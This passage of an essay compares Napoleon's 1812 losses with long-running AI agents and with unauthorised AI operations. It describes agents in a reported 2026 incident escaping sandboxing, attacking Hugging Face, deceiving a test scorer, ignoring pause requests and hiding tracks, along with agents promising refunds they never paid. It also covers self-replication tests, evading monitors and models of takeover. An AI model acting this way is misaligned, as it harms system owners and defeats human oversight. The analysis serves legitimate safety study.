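| Men lost to wastage | 95,000 | 47,500 | 35,500 |
| Share lost per 100 km | 6.9% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Share lost per day | 0.73% | 0.92% | 0.67% |

The army averaged about 10 km a day to Smolensk and 12 km a day afterwards, so distance and time rose almost together. Which of them better explains its other losses depends on how many men it lost at Borodino. If it lost 30,000 there, its other losses were nearly constant per kilometre, and distance looks like the better explanation. If it lost 42,000, they were steadier per day, and time looks better.

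Only during the long halts can the effect of time be seen apart from that of distance. If the army had kept losing 0.73% of its men a day, as it did in the summer, the 90,000 who reached Moscow would have shrunk to about 70,000 by 19 October. Instead there were 103,000, so time alone did not wear the army down at the summer rate. This comparison is limited, however, because Moscow had food and fresh regiments joined the army there.

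The army may have lost more men between Vitebsk and Smolensk than on the whole march from the Niemen to Vitebsk, though it spent most of that time resting. Clausewitz put it at 250,000 men at Vitebsk and 182,000 at Smolensk less than three weeks later, and he counted only 13,500 of the difference as detached. Minard's chart instead shows the biggest loss before Vitebsk. Clausewitz's 250,000 is a round number he gave in passing, so it is not enough to settle which account is right.

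### The armies that marched in Russia and Germany

Other armies make a better test because they differed from Napoleon's in speed, season and size. The rates below are rough, and the last two include battle losses and are based on straight-line distances.

| Army | Days | Km | Share lost | Per day | Per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main force, Niemen to Smolensk | 52 | 527 | 32% (wastage) | 0.7% | 7% |
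| York's corps in Germany, autumn 1813 | 64 | Marched back and forth | 40% (wastage) | 0.8% | – |
| Kutuzov's army, Kaluga to Vilna | About 46 | About 710 | 75% | 3% | 18% |
| Main force, Moscow to the Niemen | 56 | 905 | 98% | 7% | 37% |

York's daily loss rate is probably the best evidence against distance as the main cause of the early losses, because his corps never went far from its supplies. It suggests that Napoleon would have lost a large part of his army to hard marching, bad food and nights in the open in any two-month campaign. But York's was only one corps, and it fought five significant actions in that time, which must have added to the men's exhaustion.

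The Russian pursuit is harder to explain with Boulding's model. Kutuzov's army fell from 120,000 men to 30,000 between Kaluga and Vilna, and few of those losses came in combat. The men were marching through their own country, so they did not have to hold down the population, and peasants were not killing their foragers. Yet per kilometre they lost more than twice the share of men that Napoleon's army had lost in the summer.

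So an army can waste away even where the population is not hostile. But the Russians were also moving away from their supply depots around Kaluga, into land the French had stripped. If an army's "base" is the place it draws supplies from rather than its homeland, Kutuzov's losses fit the idea that an army's strength falls with distance from its base, but not the idea that it falls at one fixed rate.

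The season explains much of the difference. Buturlin's figure of 30,000 men lost to hardship in the first month leaves Kutuzov with about 90,000 when he was about half way to Vilna. If that figure and the count of 30,000 men at Vilna are both right, he lost twice as many, 60,000, in the next two and a half weeks, when the severe cold came. The Vilna count may leave out troops he had detached or halted to rest, so the real contrast was probably smaller.

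Speed may also have contributed to these losses. The Russians covered about 15 km a day, one and a half times the French pace on the way to Smolensk. Army size alone cannot explain the losses, since Kutuzov began with well under half as many men as Napoleon took across the Niemen.

The main force's retreat is the clearest sign that the gradient does not describe an army on the march. Taken literally, S(d) rises as d falls, so Napoleon should have grown stronger as he neared the Niemen. Instead he lost men about ten times as fast per day as on the way to Smolensk. Boulding's formula describes how much force a state can bring to bear at a given place, so it does not cover an army retreating on foot after losing its horses.

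The Russian summer retreat would be the best comparison, because both sides covered the same ground in the same weeks and only the French were moving away from their base. But the Russian starting figures are too uncertain. By Clausewitz's count, Barclay and Bagration had 140,000 men in June and 120,000 at Smolensk, a drop of a seventh. By Mark's count, they started with 187,000, so their strength fell by more than a third, about as much as that of the French. Some of that drop is Wittgenstein's corps, which stayed behind to cover St Petersburg.

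### Size, mistakes and Russian firmness

Clausewitz thought that the size of an army affected how far it could go in two opposite ways. A large army is slow. Three thousand men chasing two thousand can catch them and force them back in a few hours, but with a hundred times as many on each side the same operation takes a day or two, and the army loses men on each extra day. A large army is also harder to feed, and it gets less rest because its men spend more of the day assembling and waiting. But a small army is used up sooner. He wrote that an army of 500,000 might march on Moscow but one of 50,000 could not, even if the smaller force faced better odds. If 50,000 men had lost the same share as the main force, only about 17,000 would have been left at Moscow.

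An army's size probably mattered most in the first weeks, when the main force would have needed a front of more than 230 km to live off the land. Much smaller forces, such as York's corps and Kutuzov's army, could waste away at least as fast.

Napoleon's mistakes, from the late start to the long stay in Moscow, also deserve part of the blame. Clausewitz thought that without them 250,000 of the 600,000 men might have come back instead of 50,000. He therefore blamed them for some 200,000 of the losses and thought the other 350,000 were to be expected in such an invasion. He wrote that losing half an army was not at all unusual in such a case. He did not show how he arrived at 250,000, so the figure is only an experienced soldier's judgement.

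Clausewitz still thought the invasion failed mainly because the Russian government and people stood firm. He argued in Book VIII that nobody could conquer and hold Russia by force, even with 500,000 men, and that the campaign "could not succeed" because the shock of losing Moscow did not break Russian resolve. He rejected the common view that Napoleon had advanced too fast and too far. If Napoleon had stopped in Lithuania, he argued, the same critics would have asked why he had not taken a defenceless capital.

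There is much to support Clausewitz's argument that the campaign failed because the Russian government held firm. Alexander had decided before the war not to sign a bad peace, so his firmness did not depend on seeing the French army shrink. If he had made peace in September 1812, as he had in 1807, historians would probably regard the campaign as a victory, despite the loss of two thirds of the main force. But the argument explains why Napoleon got no peace, not why his army wasted away. It also relies on hindsight, since Clausewitz took the government's firmness as evidence that the plan could not work. And by October Alexander could refuse much more easily, because Napoleon no longer had enough men to threaten him with another march.

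### How much one campaign can prove

The main force won or at least held the field in every major battle on the way to Moscow and still lost most of its men. This one case is enough to show that winning battles does not guarantee that an army keeps its strength. The campaign also gives good evidence of how distance weakens an army. Wagon teams ate their loads, detachments stayed behind on the road, and replacements arrived late or not at all. People on the spot saw all of this, so the evidence does not depend on fitting a curve to Clausewitz's totals.

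One campaign cannot show how quickly strength falls with distance in general. Clausewitz thought that a breakdown that took about 750 km in Russia might take 375 or even 225 km elsewhere. He listed other invasions that broke down mainly because of the difficulties the attackers met, among them Frederick the Great's in Moravia in 1742 and Bohemia in 1744, the Duke of Brunswick's in France in 1792, and Masséna's in Portugal. All these armies went much less far than Napoleon's, but Clausewitz chose them because they had failed. A fair test would also need invasions that went equally deep and succeeded, and armies that covered the same distance at different speeds.

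*The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's model and tests it in a laboratory, where researchers can vary one cause at a time. When the experimenters set a higher fixed cost of entering a conflict, players were more likely to end up with separate, uncontested territories, as the model predicted. The result is evidence about how people behave when fighting has costs like these, but it cannot show how quickly a real army loses men on the march, because the experimenters set the costs themselves.

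## Do AI agents become less reliable the longer they work alone?

Napoleon's main force lost about a third of its men before Smolensk, at a rate of less than 1% a day. Small errors can add up in the same way for an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little or no human help. An agent may edit a file, run a program, read the error message and choose its next action, hundreds of times. AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, but there is much less evidence that an agent gets worse the longer it runs.

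### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. One failed step can ruin an agent's whole task, whereas an army that loses 1% of its men still has the other 99%.

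This sum assumes that the agent never corrects anything. If it makes a mistake at a share e of its steps, and detects and repairs a share r of those mistakes before they do harm, its chance of success is

(1 − e·(1 − r))ⁿ.

The table shows the result for an agent that makes a mistake at 1% of its steps.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
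| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes can therefore work ten times as long with the same chance of success. The formula slightly overstates agents' reliability, because fixes take extra steps and can introduce new mistakes.

An agent can also start again. If each attempt at the 100-step task has a 37% chance of success, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed. This only helps if a reliable check, such as an automatic test, can identify the successful attempt. That is easy for a program with tests, but much harder for a choice of research topic.

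Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. An agent that writes the wrong delivery date in its notes will read it the next day and act on it. The failure rate per step then rises during the run, which is what it would mean for an agent to become less reliable over time.

It takes tests at several task lengths to tell whether an agent becomes less reliable as it works, because a rising error rate and a fixed one can produce the same success rate at a single length. An agent whose error rate per step climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over 100 steps finishes 37% of the time, the same as an agent whose rate stays at 1%. But at 50 steps, the first agent succeeds 69% of the time and the second 61%.

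### What METR's time horizon counts

The best-known tests of AI agents on tasks of different lengths come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%.

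METR describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, based on how long a task takes a human, so it does not show whether an agent becomes less reliable as it runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a model with a 16-hour horizon has not necessarily worked alone for 16 hours. The human times also come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would often need less time.

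METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) interprets its results as a sign that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills each step requires. This is consistent with errors compounding over many steps. But longer tasks probably also contain harder steps, and the time horizon does not separate the two effects.

When METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about 3 hours for 80%. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% threshold doesn't measure dependability. He has a point, since few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon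 would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate, much as a radioactive substance decays. For every minute of human work in a task, the agent runs the same small risk of failing, however much it has already done. If h is the agent's half-life, it succeeds at a task of length t with probability

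S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The half-life, h, is then the 50% horizon. Solving S(t) = 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data fairly well, but he did not claim it would hold for other kinds of task.

The next table compares his prediction with METR's figures. The figures for OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5 are as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

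| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ord's prediction for 80% | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 h or more | About 3 h | 5 h 9 min or more | 0.19 or less |

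The actual 80% horizon is shorter than predicted in all four rows, though no single row is decisive. The gap is largest for Claude Opus 4.5, but its 50% horizon is also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The bottom of that range would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as 4 hours, which would raise its ratio to at most 0.25.

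If agents became more likely to fail the further they got into a task, they would do well on short tasks, but their success rate would drop sharply on longer ones. Their 80% horizon would then be more than 0.32 of their 50% horizon. If the failure rate rose in proportion to the length already covered, for example, the ratio would be 0.57. METR's ratios are below 0.32, because its agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

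Differences between tasks could explain this. If an agent had a half-life of 16 hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half, its average success rate would fall to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours, even though it failed at a constant rate within each task. The ratio of those two times is 0.22, the same as o3's. A wider gap between the two half-lives would lower the ratio further.

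These differences are large in METR's results for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of the same length were equally risky, as Ord's model assumes in its simplest form, six attempts would all end the same way on only about 3% to 7% of tasks. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length were therefore caused by something about the particular tasks, rather than by random slips that could have happened on any task.

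OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides separate evidence from tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At a constant failure rate, they would complete about 21% (0.46 × 0.46) of tasks twice as long, but they completed an estimated 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. In March, the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where a constant rate predicts 5%. The comparison is rough because these are the company's own estimates and researchers may choose which long tasks to hand over.

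In OpenAI's tasks, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring a training run can presumably take many hours, so longer jobs are not always harder.

### What happened when agents ran for a long time

Experiments that keep one agent at the same job come closer to measuring decay in reliability. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders goods by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. None of these actions is difficult, but the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing them sensibly over a run of more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

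The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the game. But its worst run finished below the $500 it had started with, and every model had some runs that collapsed. A typical collapse began with a small mistake. The agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock goods it did not have, and concluded that something was badly wrong. In one run, the agent declared the business closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Agents rarely recovered from these collapses.

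Andon Labs found no clear link between when a run collapsed and when the model's context window filled up. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and older material drops out when it is full, which would be an obvious cause of decay in a long run. The lack of a link suggests sudden derailment more than gradual decline, although five runs per model are too few to show whether the risk of derailment rose with time.

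Claude also ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money, partly because Claude let staff talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes below cost. Around 1 April, Claude claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie. It then went back to normal work, and Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode had begun or ended. Claude made bad deals from early on and recovered from its strangest failure, so the length of the run alone does not explain its problems. In a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop largely stopped losing money, though people could still trick the AI.

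In late 2025 Andon Labs released a harder version of the simulation, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.5 with about $5,000. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Google claimed that its model had used its tools consistently for the whole year without drifting off task. The company had an interest in saying so, but a model that had collapsed halfway through could hardly have finished with $5,500.

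Later models did not run the business especially well. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000 in the year. Opus 4.6 also made some of its profit through bad conduct, such as promising refunds it did not pay. So a run can stay coherent for a year and still go wrong in ways its final balance does not show.

The evidence does not show that AI agents generally become less reliable the longer they work, although some early long runs did collapse and not recover. Agents fail more on longer tasks, but the type of task matters so much that length alone predicts success poorly. A single fixed failure rate does not fit the evidence well either. It may still be a useful approximation for one agent on one kind of work, but nobody seems to have published enough long runs to test that.

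### How fast the limits have moved

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. On METR's chart, the horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview nine months later. That is at least a sevenfold increase, or a doubling every 3.2 months or less.

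In November 2026, METR published a new version of its chart, with much longer tasks, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed, so the one-week figure is less certain than GPT-5's two hours.

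METR also added tasks whose results no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One would expect repair to fail on such tasks, since an agent cannot easily fix a mistake it has no way of detecting. However, Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out borderline above METR's bar on the evaluation-design task, when every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

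Agents seem to be improving about half as fast on OpenAI's real research tasks as on METR's benchmark. Their success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. If Ord's formula holds as a rough conversion, their half-life grew from about 1.4 to 2.7 hours, doubling every seven or eight months. The tasks of four to eight hours give nearly the same pace.

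The gap between how agents perform on benchmarks and at work is widest when high reliability is required. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because a task that METR timed on a newcomer can take a specialist as little as a tenth of the time. The rest probably reflects real work being messier, with incomplete instructions and no automatic tests. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a test.

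## Could an AI's remote operations waste away as the Grande Armée did?

An AI system acting through networks does not get hungry or cold, but it depends on machines, accounts and electricity that belong to other people. A remote operation is work that an AI system does on machines it does not run on, or through people it cannot supervise in person. Coding agents do such work every day with permission. The comparison with 1812 concerns unauthorised operations, where the owners of the machines try to drive the intruder out.

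A remote AI operation needs a base. Most of the strongest models run in data centres their developers control, and an agent working on machines elsewhere sends its commands from there. The developer can end the operation by switching off its own machines. The Russians had no such control over Napoleon's supply depot at Danzig. An AI system might also copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to machines outside its developer's control. The developer could not switch those copies off, but the copies would have to find and pay for everything they used.

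### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent opened an unauthorised message board on 8 July, and more than 50 were posting on it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents used such a board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

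Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. By its count, as summarised in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign had lasted about four and a half days and included some 17,600 actions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese AI model whose weights anyone can download.

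Agents remained active inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert that day led the company to begin shutting down its test runs, and it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details. Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI realised its agents were behind the break-in, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

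The operation grew quickly as agents joined what others had begun. The agents did not copy themselves; OpenAI had started all of them for its test and was paying for their computing power. The incident therefore provides evidence about recruitment but little about self-replication. The incident was also too short to reveal a slow decline. Napoleon's main force would have lost only about 3% of its men in four and a half days at the rate of wastage it suffered before Smolensk.

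### Supply and foraging

Napoleon's wagons delivered less with every kilometre because the horses ate part of the load. An AI agent can send commands to another continent almost as easily as to the next room, so Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which power declines with distance, is close to zero for software. Time still matters, because somebody has to pay for the computing power every day.

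Suppose an AI system obtains $100,000 and rents ten servers at $500 a day each. Its money lasts 20 days. If each server earns $400 a day, the money lasts 100 days, and if each earns more than $500, the system can rent more servers. An army could not usually support itself this way, because soldiers who stopped to earn or grow their food were not marching or fighting. A server can do paid work and carry on the operation at the same time, although each job takes up part of its capacity.

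The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI systems have the skills to supply themselves. *RepliBench* describes its tests of autonomous replication, in which an AI system creates copies of itself that can go on spreading across the internet. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

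The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the machines they had obtained and to keep their access to them. In the terms of 1812, they were better at foraging than at holding captured towns. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself.

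An AI system that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. In ten independent attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, but each failure would give defenders another chance to notice it. The real odds were probably lower, because the models were weakest at the last stages. However, these tests covered models released up to October 2025, and agents can now handle much longer tasks, so the weakness at keeping access may have shrunk.

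French soldiers soon ate the food around Vitebsk and Moscow and had to forage further away each week, but a server that an intruder controls keeps providing the same computing power until its owner notices. An AI operation could therefore stay in one place without running out of supplies, though the longer it stayed, the more likely somebody would be to find it.

### Scorched earth and garrisons

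Computer owners can do something similar to scorched earth by cancelling passwords, closing accounts, disconnecting machines, or wiping and reinstalling them. The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing a briefing Hugging Face gave to security professionals, reports that the company's staff rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure after the break-in. The company did not disclose the cost.

Wiping a server usually does less lasting damage than burning a village, because the owner can restore the server from backups. Defenders can therefore wipe a server more readily than Russian peasants could burn their grain, and can do so within hours. But they may hesitate when people depend on the machine. A hospital or a power company cannot easily disconnect its systems for a week, so an intruder might last longer there than on a company's test server.

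Defenders also have to understand what they are removing. In early July, OpenAI's security staff responded to the first signs of trouble by removing exposed login details and rebuilding the affected service. This happened to wipe the agents' message board, but the staff did not know how much the agents had been using it. By 8 July, the day of the rebuild, agents had a new board and internet access again. The Russians had a similar problem in the summer of 1812, when burning one supply depot did not stop an army that could march on to the next village.

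When a software maker fixes a weakness, everyone who installs the update is protected from attacks that use it. An AI operation that depends on one weakness could therefore lose most of the computers it had broken into within a few days, whereas Napoleon never lost all his supply depots at once.

By Borodino, Napoleon had left 27,000 men of his main force in garrisons. An AI system might hold a captured machine with a small program and very little computing power, so detachments would hardly weaken it. But each captured machine would give somebody another chance to discover the operation. Suppose each machine's owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the intruder on any given day. With 41 machines, the chance that at least one owner notices is 4% in a day and about 71% over a month. With 1,000 machines, it is 63% in a single day.

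These figures assume that the owners notice independently. In practice, a warning from one owner would often lead others to check, so a large operation would be even harder to hide, though a small one might escape notice for a long time.

### Stragglers

An operation could weaken while all its agents were still running if they stopped working toward a common goal. Some of this happened in July. OpenAI reports that agents got in each other's way and that some ignored others' requests to pause. Newsbeast writes that the agents repeated finished work and produced large amounts of disconnected commands and text, which Hugging Face took as a sign that they were losing track of what they were doing.

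In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that she was surprised how often agents helped the group without any benefit to their own tasks. Several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, whereas French stragglers rarely did anything similar for their regiments.

From OpenAI's point of view, all 700 attackers were deserters, since they had left the tasks it gave them. In 1812, men who left the ranks to live by plunder weakened the army. The agents who left their tasks in July formed a force of their own, partly because the message board made it easy to find one another and share work. Stragglers on the Smolensk road had no such way to organise.

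Agents also spread mistakes through shared messages, much as lice spread typhus in crowded huts. Most agents joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many wrongly believed that the scorer would reject the answers they already had, and they passed this belief on. This mistake kept them working for days without raising their scores.

An agent that goes wrong in a long run can make its own task fail, but other agents may be able to continue the work. One of the agents that led the effort to deceive the scorer had received its work from another agent with the same task and a smaller budget. The operation could therefore outlast individual agents if their notes were accurate enough to use.

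### Why software might not waste away

The most important difference between an AI and an army is that an AI can be copied. A recruit needed months of training and then a march of weeks or months from Germany or France. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. Each copy has all the skills of the original. The weights may be easy to get, because anyone can download those of open models. According to data the UK AI Security Institute cites, open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months.

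Distance also hardly slows software down. The French intendant-general estimated that a convoy of wounded would take fifty days to get from Moscow to the Niemen, while a message can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second. An agent doesn't need sleep or shelter, and restarting it returns it to its original condition. Most of what killed Napoleon's soldiers on the way to Smolensk therefore wouldn't affect it.

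Some writers go further and argue that AI could remove the remaining limits itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that AI systems might overcome a shortage of computing power or energy that held back AI research by speeding up the design and production of better chips. That might be true over several years, but it would not help an unauthorised operation over a few weeks, because chip factories take years to build and need thousands of workers.

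### What it would still depend on

Every copy of the AI needs a physical machine with electricity, cooling and a network connection, and other people control all three. The machines also wear out, but slowly. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after six and a half years. In the first months, wear would therefore matter much less than losing access, and a power cut would stop a data centre almost at once.

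An AI system also needs people for physical tasks such as replacing a failed disk or opening a locked room. It could hire or persuade them, or deceive them about whom they were working for. These helpers could change their minds, talk to the police or take the money without doing the work. Napoleon's Prussian allies deserted him once it was safe, and people working for an AI system they could not see would probably have even less reason to be loyal.

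Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate how much damage a loss of control causes from how hard it is to interrupt. They recommend limiting each AI system's resources and authorisations to the minimum its task requires, which is a little like stocking fewer magazines along the enemy's road. It also means that much of an unauthorised operation's strength would come from decisions people made before it started. The break-in at Hugging Face caused real harm but was fairly easy to interrupt once both companies acted, so it probably belongs in their mildest category, deviation.

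Defenders also get better with practice. Kutuzov's army recovered while Napoleon waited in Moscow, and people who have just dealt with an intrusion know what to look for next time. Newsbeast reports that the agents covered their tracks poorly. But future AI agents will also be more capable and may learn from public accounts of this incident, so it is hard to say which side will improve faster.

### Small forces that won far from home

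Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, argued in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small force can win far from home. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against the orders of his superiors, and held the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had largely completed Portugal's plan to control the trade there.

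Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it was stronger than everybody else combined. He argues that the conquerors had a modest lead in technology, and that Afonso's opponents had nearly the same weapons as he did. Experience in strategy and diplomacy made the difference. The conquerors set local rulers against each other and judged better than their opponents which promises they could break. An AI system with a similar advantage might not need miraculous weapons. It might advise one human faction against another and gradually become the real ruler.

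The most serious objection from readers was that the conquests in the Americas succeeded mainly because of smallpox and other diseases from Europe. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso. He also estimated that Cortés had about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, so even a 90% cut in the Aztecs' strength would have left him outnumbered a hundred to one. One critic replied that a state that loses nine tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength might fall by far more than 90%. A 99.9% fall would have made the two sides equal.

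Neither figure fits the war in Mexico well. The native population fell by about 90%, but over most of a century, and smallpox reached the capital only in 1520, halfway through the fighting. Disease probably helped Cortés a good deal without explaining his victory. Kokotajlo later read three long histories of the conquests and decided that his original argument held.

Other readers pointed out that Afonso took trading ports rather than whole countries, and that better ships and predictable monsoon winds gave him a large advantage. This objection seems right, and ships also made supply easier, because a fleet could bring food, guns and reinforcements from Portugal far more cheaply than wagons could have by land. His campaign therefore shows what happens when the loss-of-strength gradient is low, a situation close to that of software.

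Cortés and Pizarro show how a force can live off the country. By Clausewitz's rule, a district of about 150 people could feed 500 men for several days, and central Mexico was far more densely populated than Lithuania. They also gained allies. By the time Cortés besieged the capital, tens of thousands of local warriors who hated Aztec rule were fighting beside him. Napoleon's army turned most of the peasants along its road against it by plundering.

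Kokotajlo's three examples are all victories, but small expeditions could also waste away. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. He found little food and no lasting allies, and only four survivors reached Spanish Mexico eight years later. Narváez and Cortés both came from Spain and had similar weapons. One important difference was that local people fed Cortés's men and fought for them. Such help could also matter for an AI system that needs people to do physical work.

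### When an operation would shrink or grow

A simple sum brings these conditions together. Let N be the number of working agents, s the number that arrive from the base each day, f the daily share by which the agents increase their own numbers with resources they find, and w the share that owners shut down or that otherwise fail. The daily change is

s + (f − w)·N.

Before Smolensk, Napoleon's main force lost about 0.73% of its men a day and received almost no replacements. He would have needed about 2,200 replacements a day to keep 301,000 men in the ranks.

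Suppose an AI operation receives 50 agents a day from its base, and each day also adds 10% to its numbers and loses 20%. It settles at 500 agents. If the base stops sending agents, its numbers halve about every week. If it instead gains 20% a day and loses 10%, its numbers double about every week even without a base. In a real operation, these rates would change as it grew and as defenders responded.

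| | Towards decay | Towards growth |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals from the base (s) | The developer watches its agents and stops them | The developer goes on paying without knowing |
| Gains on the way (f) | Providers check who rents their machines, and owners fix known weaknesses | Agents earn more than they cost, and people help them |
| Losses (w) | Owners share warnings and can rebuild quickly | Few owners are looking, or they cannot afford to disconnect |
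| Speed | Defenders respond before the operation has doubled many times | The operation grows much faster than defenders can respond |

Speed could matter more than anything else in the table. An operation that doubled every day would be eight times as large after three days and about a thousand times as large after ten. Hugging Face stopped its intruders within days, but a company without AI specialists might have taken much longer.

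Cotra worries most about an operation hidden inside an AI company, where it would already be at its base and the company would keep supplying it with computing power. The agents could reduce their losses by interfering with the systems that monitor them. The company would also keep training more capable models, which might join and strengthen the operation. In August 2026 she thought agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months, and that it could plausibly grow into a takeover.

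Her argument rests largely on how much worse this incident was than those of six months earlier. She accepts that the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky or plan for the long term. One reader suggested that they may only have been trying to complete their tasks and found that hiding information helped. Such agents would have little reason to keep an operation going after the test ended.

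Even so, nobody stopped the agents quickly. One left the first unauthorised note during training on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI saw message-board activity in late May. The people who handled the July alert did not understand its significance, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs only on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first note.
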